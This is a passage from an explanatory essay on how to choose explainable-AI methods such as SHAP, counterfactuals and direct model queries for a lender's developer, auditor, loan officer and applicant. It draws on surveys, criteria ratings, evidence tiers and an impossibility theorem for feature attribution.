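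Feature attribution was the most common choice, but respondents named 16 techniques for it. About a quarter hadn't known which method to choose. More worryingly, 24% had not checked whether their explanations were correct, and most of them had assumed so because the explanations matched their expectations.

The sample was small, and 71% of the respondents worked at universities. People who found explanations useful may also have been more willing to answer. Even without such bias, 53% of 34 people is consistent with a share of about 35% to 70% in a wider population.

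Research papers offer practitioners limited help, since most of the 617 conference papers proposed new methods and only 11% included a user study. These figures are uncertain because a language model classified the papers. The researchers checked 25 of its answers and agreed with 22, so its true accuracy could be from about 69% to 97%. Errors matter most for rare features such as user studies. If the model wrongly reported a user study in 5% of the papers that had none, more than four of the 11 percentage points would be mistakes. The sample also left out human-computer interaction conferences, where user studies are more common.

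### What experts and users say they need

One way to choose is to ask people which properties matter for which purpose. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, collected 12 criteria from earlier work. Six are familiar: faithfulness, stability, completeness, brevity, comprehensibility and actionability. The others are communicating the model's uncertainty, "translucence" (being open about the explanation's own limits), interactivity, coherence with what the reader already knows, novelty and personalisation.

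Liao and colleagues asked 35 experts in explainable AI to rate each criterion's importance from 1 to 5 in six contexts. Each expert considered one of five applications, such as evaluating loan applications. Another 32 people, recruited online and experienced in investing, rated the criteria for an investment assistant. This second group skipped the model improvement context, since few of them had done it. The table gives the three criteria with the highest combined averages. It also gives each group's ratings of interactivity and personalisation, which Liao and colleagues highlight as criteria that experts and users viewed differently.

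| Context | Rated highest | Interactivity: experts, users | Personalisation: experts, users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving a model | Faithfulness, stability, uncertainty | 3.33, – | 2.67, – |
| Assessing what a system can do | Comprehensibility, uncertainty, translucence | 3.80, 3.75 | 3.63, 4.28 |
| Making a decision | Uncertainty, translucence, faithfulness | 4.29, 3.81 | 3.43, 3.75 |
| Adjusting how a system behaves | Translucence, uncertainty, faithfulness | 4.31, 3.97 | 2.94, 4.09 |
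| Learning about a field | Stability, faithfulness, comprehensibility | 3.86, 4.03 | 3.57, 4.06 |
| Auditing a model | Faithfulness, translucence, completeness | 3.89, 3.97 | 2.57, 3.19 |

Experts ranked interactivity first for decisions, while users ranked it seventh. Users wanted personalisation more than experts did in every context they rated. Liao and colleagues suggest that users may prefer a system that offers the right explanation unasked to one they have to question, but the groups may also have understood the terms differently. The groups' overall ratings of the criteria differed significantly. It is less certain that their disagreement varied with the context, because the interaction between group and context was not significant.

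These ratings are all opinions. Nobody used an explanation to make a decision or audit a model, and people can be wrong about what helps them. The fraud analysts, for example, became more certain but no more accurate when they were given explanations. None of the six contexts describes someone who wants to contest or reverse a decision about herself, so we can learn little from the ratings about the rejected applicant.

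Liao and colleagues propose measuring a method on all 12 criteria, multiplying each score by the criterion's importance rating in a given context and adding up the results. A low total would be a warning against using the method there. This works badly when one property is indispensable. In auditing, faithfulness has the highest rating, 4.66, but that is only 11% of the total weight. If scores run from 0 to 1, a completely unfaithful explanation with 0.8 on everything else gets 31.4 points, while a perfectly faithful one with 0.6 on everything else gets 28.2. The lender's auditor therefore needs a minimum score for faithfulness that a high score for personalisation cannot offset.

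### Documents for matching needs to methods

Vermeire, Laugel and colleagues (2021), in *How to choose an Explainability Method?*, propose documenting methods and needs separately. An "ID card" for each method records which models and data it works with, what its output looks like, how to run it, and properties including faithfulness, stability and computing time. A "needs card" records the business process, the reader's background, what the reader wants to do, and constraints such as time and confidentiality. A data scientist fills in the needs card with the help of a questionnaire, which covers, for instance, whether the reader always needs an explanation and whether the lender may show data about other people.

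Some mismatches are easy to spot. If the needs card prohibits showing applicants other customers' data, the lender can rule out letters that show similar past customers. Most matches are harder, because one property can serve several needs and one need can depend on several properties. Vermeire and colleagues therefore have an expert make the match for each case and record the reasons and risks, instead of following a general rule. When they published the proposal, they had not tested whether methods chosen this way met stakeholders' needs.

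*Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2019) combines both sides in one document with 36 entries. These cover what a method can technically do, how people interact with it, how usable its explanations are, what security risks it creates and how researchers have validated it. The sheet separates a method's theoretical abilities from those of a particular implementation, which can be much weaker. For example, a counterfactual method could in principle answer an applicant's follow-up questions, but many programs only print a single counterfactual.

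Computing time is easy to measure, but entries such as coherence depend on the reader, so whoever fills in the sheet can only argue for an answer. Sokol and Flach think a method's designers are best placed to do this. Designers know their method well but have an interest in its reputation, which is a reason to welcome the paper's other suggestion, that anyone in the field may contribute. Vermeire and colleagues object that "complexity" may refer to an explanation's length, its format or the inputs it mentions, so a general answer may be too vague for the lender, and an answer written for the lender is hard to reuse.

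### Grading the evidence for a method

A completed card describes a method but doesn't show how strong the evidence for it is. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) proposes five tiers of evidence, called TRUST. The examples in the last column apply the tiers to explanations for loan officers.

| Tier | Evidence required | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundations | The model predicts well, the explanation reflects it, and the information is relevant to named people and a named task | The explanation points officers to entries they can check |
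| 2. Expert grounding | Independent experts review the explanations, ideally without knowing which ones are fakes | Credit analysts judge real and random lists of reasons |
| 3. Shared understanding | Explanations survive small changes in the data, and different readers take them the same way | Officers and auditors read "high utilisation" alike |
| 4. Transfer | The method works on dozens of datasets and tasks, including some with known answers | It finds planted errors in several loan products |
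| 5. Prospective validation | Somebody acts on the explanation, and a new test confirms the benefit | Officers overturn more wrongful rejections in a trial |

Sanchez and Yu grade a method on each tier as "robust", "partial" or "unaddressed", mostly without fixed thresholds. Of the four methods they grade, iterative random forests do best, with "robust" on three tiers. This method looks for combinations of inputs that recur across many decision trees, and biologists have used it to find interacting genes. Yu helped develop all four methods, and the framework grew out of the work on iterative random forests, so the high grade isn't independent support for the method or the framework.

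Another grader could reach different results. The "robust" grade for prospective validation is based partly on 20 interactions in fruit flies, 80% of which existing literature had already confirmed. That is good evidence, but it isn't prospective. In a study of heart disease, however, laboratory experiments confirmed four of five new suggestions.

A method can also score well on a later tier without scoring as well on the earlier ones. One neuroscience method is rated "robust" on the fifth tier but only "partial" on the first four. The fifth tier is close to the lender's requirement that officers overturn more wrongful rejections, but success with genes is little evidence that a method would meet that requirement.

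### What a stated task changes

Stating a task precisely can show that a popular method can't do it. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove this for attribution methods with two properties. The first, which they call completeness, requires the attributions to add up to the difference between this applicant's score and the average score of a comparison group, and is unrelated to coverage. The second, linearity, requires that if the model adds up a separate effect for each input, an input's attribution depends only on its own effect. SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients, which adds up the model's rate of change along a path from a comparison case to the applicant.

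Suppose utilisation makes its own separate contribution to the score, and two models differ only in that contribution:

| Utilisation | 10% | 45% | 50% | 55% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 3.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Model B | 1 | 4.5 | 4 | 3.5 | 3 |

The applicant's utilisation is 50%, which contributes 4 in both models. Half of the comparison group is at 10% and half at 90%, so the group's average contribution is 2 in both. The attribution is therefore 4 − 2 = +2 in both. If she lowers her utilisation to 45%, her estimated risk falls under model A and rises under model B. Someone who sees only the +2 can't tell which will happen.

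The theorem generalises this. Suppose a person must decide from the attribution alone which of two behaviours a model shows near the applicant. Let specificity be the chance of a correct answer when the model shows the first behaviour, and sensitivity the chance when it shows the second, each in the worst case. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss also achieves this, with 0.5 for each, and no rule for reading the attributions can guarantee more. The result holds only for model classes flexible enough to behave one way near the applicant and another way elsewhere, such as neural networks. It doesn't apply if the lender knows that its model is linear.

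A worst case may be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients predicted about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and simple gradients, which depend only on the model's behaviour near the case, did much better on some of the tabular data but not on images.

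This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' lending test, in which hypothetical applicants quickly lowered their predicted risk by resetting features to the average in the order SHAP ranked them. SHAP compares an applicant with other people, so it suits a question about moving to the average better than one about a change of five percentage points.

The choice of method also depends on what the lender already knows about its model. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model might behave. By this standard, SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, and counterfactuals are uninformative if the model could be any smooth function. Both become informative for suitably simple models, such as trees of limited depth. An uninformative counterfactual can still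 be all an applicant needs, because it correctly gives the decision for one altered application, and she may intend to make that change.

The simplest way to answer a well-defined question is often to query the model. Two queries settle whether 45% utilisation would lower this applicant's score: one with her present figure and one with the new one. Bilodeau and colleagues also calculate how many queries it takes to find out whether a feature matters anywhere within a range δ. If the output never changes by more than L times the change in the feature, n random queries detect an effect of at least ε with probability

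1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and never raise a false alarm. With L = 1, a range of 0.05 and an effect of 0.01, five queries give a 92% chance. For ten features that may change together, a chance above 90% takes about 20,000 queries. A model made of decision trees can jump, so no such L exists for it. But utilisation in whole percentages from 0 to 100 has only 101 values, and the developer can try them all.

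### When methods disagree

In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the data scientists said they had come across conflicting explanations in their daily work. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) notes that when explanations conflict, practitioners have little concrete evidence about which to trust. It proposes letting developers control the amount of disagreement when they train a model.

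That could spare developers surprises, but agreement doesn't show that an explanation answers the reader's question. SHAP and integrated gradients both give +2 for models A and B, and neither shows what a lower utilisation would do. The gradient, which measures the effect of a very small change in the applicant's own utilisation, is positive for model A and negative for model B. For model B, it therefore has the opposite sign to SHAP's value, but both numbers are correct because SHAP compares the applicant with other people.

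Taking a vote among methods or averaging their results would hide this difference. If the applicant wants to know what happens at 45%, the lender can run the model at 45% without deciding which method to believe. Some disagreements reveal a fault. For example, two runs of approximate SHAP may name different top factors because the samples were too small. The lender can test for that by increasing the sample size and checking whether the results converge.

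### Working back from the lender's tasks

The lender can derive the needed properties from a task by listing the ways a person might get it wrong and asking what would prevent each one. A loan officer who has ten minutes to find out whether a file error caused a rejection might never look at the incorrect entry, run out of time, or misread a number as the effect of correcting an entry. So the explanation has to point to entries whose correction would reverse the decision, be short, and use numbers that mean what she takes them to mean. Novelty and personalisation would not prevent any of these mistakes.

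In the four-factor case, SHAP fails the first of these conditions. Its two largest attributions are the delinquency and the inquiries, but correcting either one alone leaves the score at 6.5 or 7, still above the rejection threshold of 6. Correcting either the short history or the utilisation reverses the rejection, but an officer with room for only two factors would see neither of these.

Four queries, one for each correction, produce the right list. They would miss a case where the decision reverses only when two corrections are made together. With 40 entries, checking each correction alone and every pair takes 820 queries, which usually run quickly on an ordinary credit model.

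The next table does the same for one task for each of the lender's four people. The last column gives a result that should make the lender drop a method, even a well-known one. The auditor's threshold is invented, and the officer's comes from the lender's requirement.

| Task | Needed properties | Candidate methods | Drop the method if |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer detects a data leak she doesn't suspect | Covers all inputs; makes unusual reliance visible | Average SHAP values; retraining without each input in turn | Developers who see it distinguish leaky from sound models no better than those who see only the accuracy |
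| The auditor checks whether a rejection notice gives the true reasons | Faithful to this score; gives no credit to unused inputs; repeatable | Queries with altered applications; interventional SHAP | Auditors approve more than 5% of notices with a planted false reason |
| The officer overturns rejections caused by file errors | Points to decisive entries; brief; easy to read correctly | Effect of correcting each entry; similar past customers | It adds fewer than 20 points of error-based rejections overturned, or more than 2 points of sound ones |
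| The applicant qualifies when she reapplies | Actionable; correct about the altered application; valid until she reapplies | Counterfactuals limited to changes she accepts | Applicants who get the advice hold loans a year later no more often than those who don't |

The candidate methods are guesses about what could work, and the tests in the last column determine whether they do. Interventional SHAP is a candidate for the auditor because it assigns zero to unused inputs, but the auditor also needs to know whether a notice's "principal reason" means a large contribution or a decisive one. The two differ in the four-factor case. If the law leaves the meaning open, someone has to settle it before the test can begin.

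If several methods pass their tests, ease of implementation is a sensible way to choose among them. It was the most common reason given in the practitioner survey.

### Tasks that call for something else

The auditor needs faithfulness, but some tasks don't require it. Moshkovitz and colleagues mention a user who only wants to know whether to rely on one particular output. Suppose an officer has to decide which disputed rejections deserve a close look. Her screen shows that 40% of past disputed rejections where the file showed utilisation above 90% turned out to result from a wrong entry. This doesn't show how the model computed the score, and one might reasonably refuse to call it an explanation of the model. It can still help her more than a faithful list of 40 attributions. It has to be accurate about the disputes rather than faithful to the model. If the 40% is right and still holds,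 between about 66 and 94 of the next 200 such disputes should involve a wrong entry.

In other cases the best choice is to give the officer no explanation. If applicants' documents are in a form that software can read, the lender can have a program compare them with the credit file, flag any mismatch and run the model again on the corrected file. The officer then sees that the utilisation figure was wrong and that the corrected application passes. That is enough for her to overturn the rejection, and a list of SHAP values would only give her more to read. The lender can test this by adding the list for a random half of its officers. If they are slower and no more accurate, as happened with the fraud analysts, it should leave the list out, though the applicant would still be entitled to her notice.

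Sometimes no single method can give two people the explanations they need. An auditor comparing similar applicants may want their explanations to change gradually from one applicant to the next. But Bilodeau and colleagues cite a proof by Fokkema and colleagues that attribution methods which change gradually can fail to give recourse where the right direction of change switches. Suppose a lender would grant an applicant an unsecured loan of up to £5,000 or a secured loan of at least £15,000, and nothing in between. Her shortest way to approval is to ask for less if she has asked for £9,000, but more if she has asked for £11,000. An attribution that changes gradually from one direction to the other must pass through zero, and an applicant at that point gets no advice. She needs a counterfactual that switches abruptly, even though it makes the auditor's comparison harder.

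The applicant and the auditor also need different amounts of detail. Martens and colleagues give the example of a letter telling an applicant that she would have got the loan with an income above $3,000, which discloses the bank's threshold. An outsider who saw only approvals and refusals would need about ten test applications to find that threshold to the nearest $10 in a range of $10,000. Sokol and Flach suggest protecting such figures with vague directions like "slightly more", but an applicant can't plan around that. They also point out that an explanation for certification will usually reveal more than one for customers. The lender can therefore give the applicant an exact figure for one change she could make, and give the auditor every threshold in confidence, with copies of the letters to check against the model.
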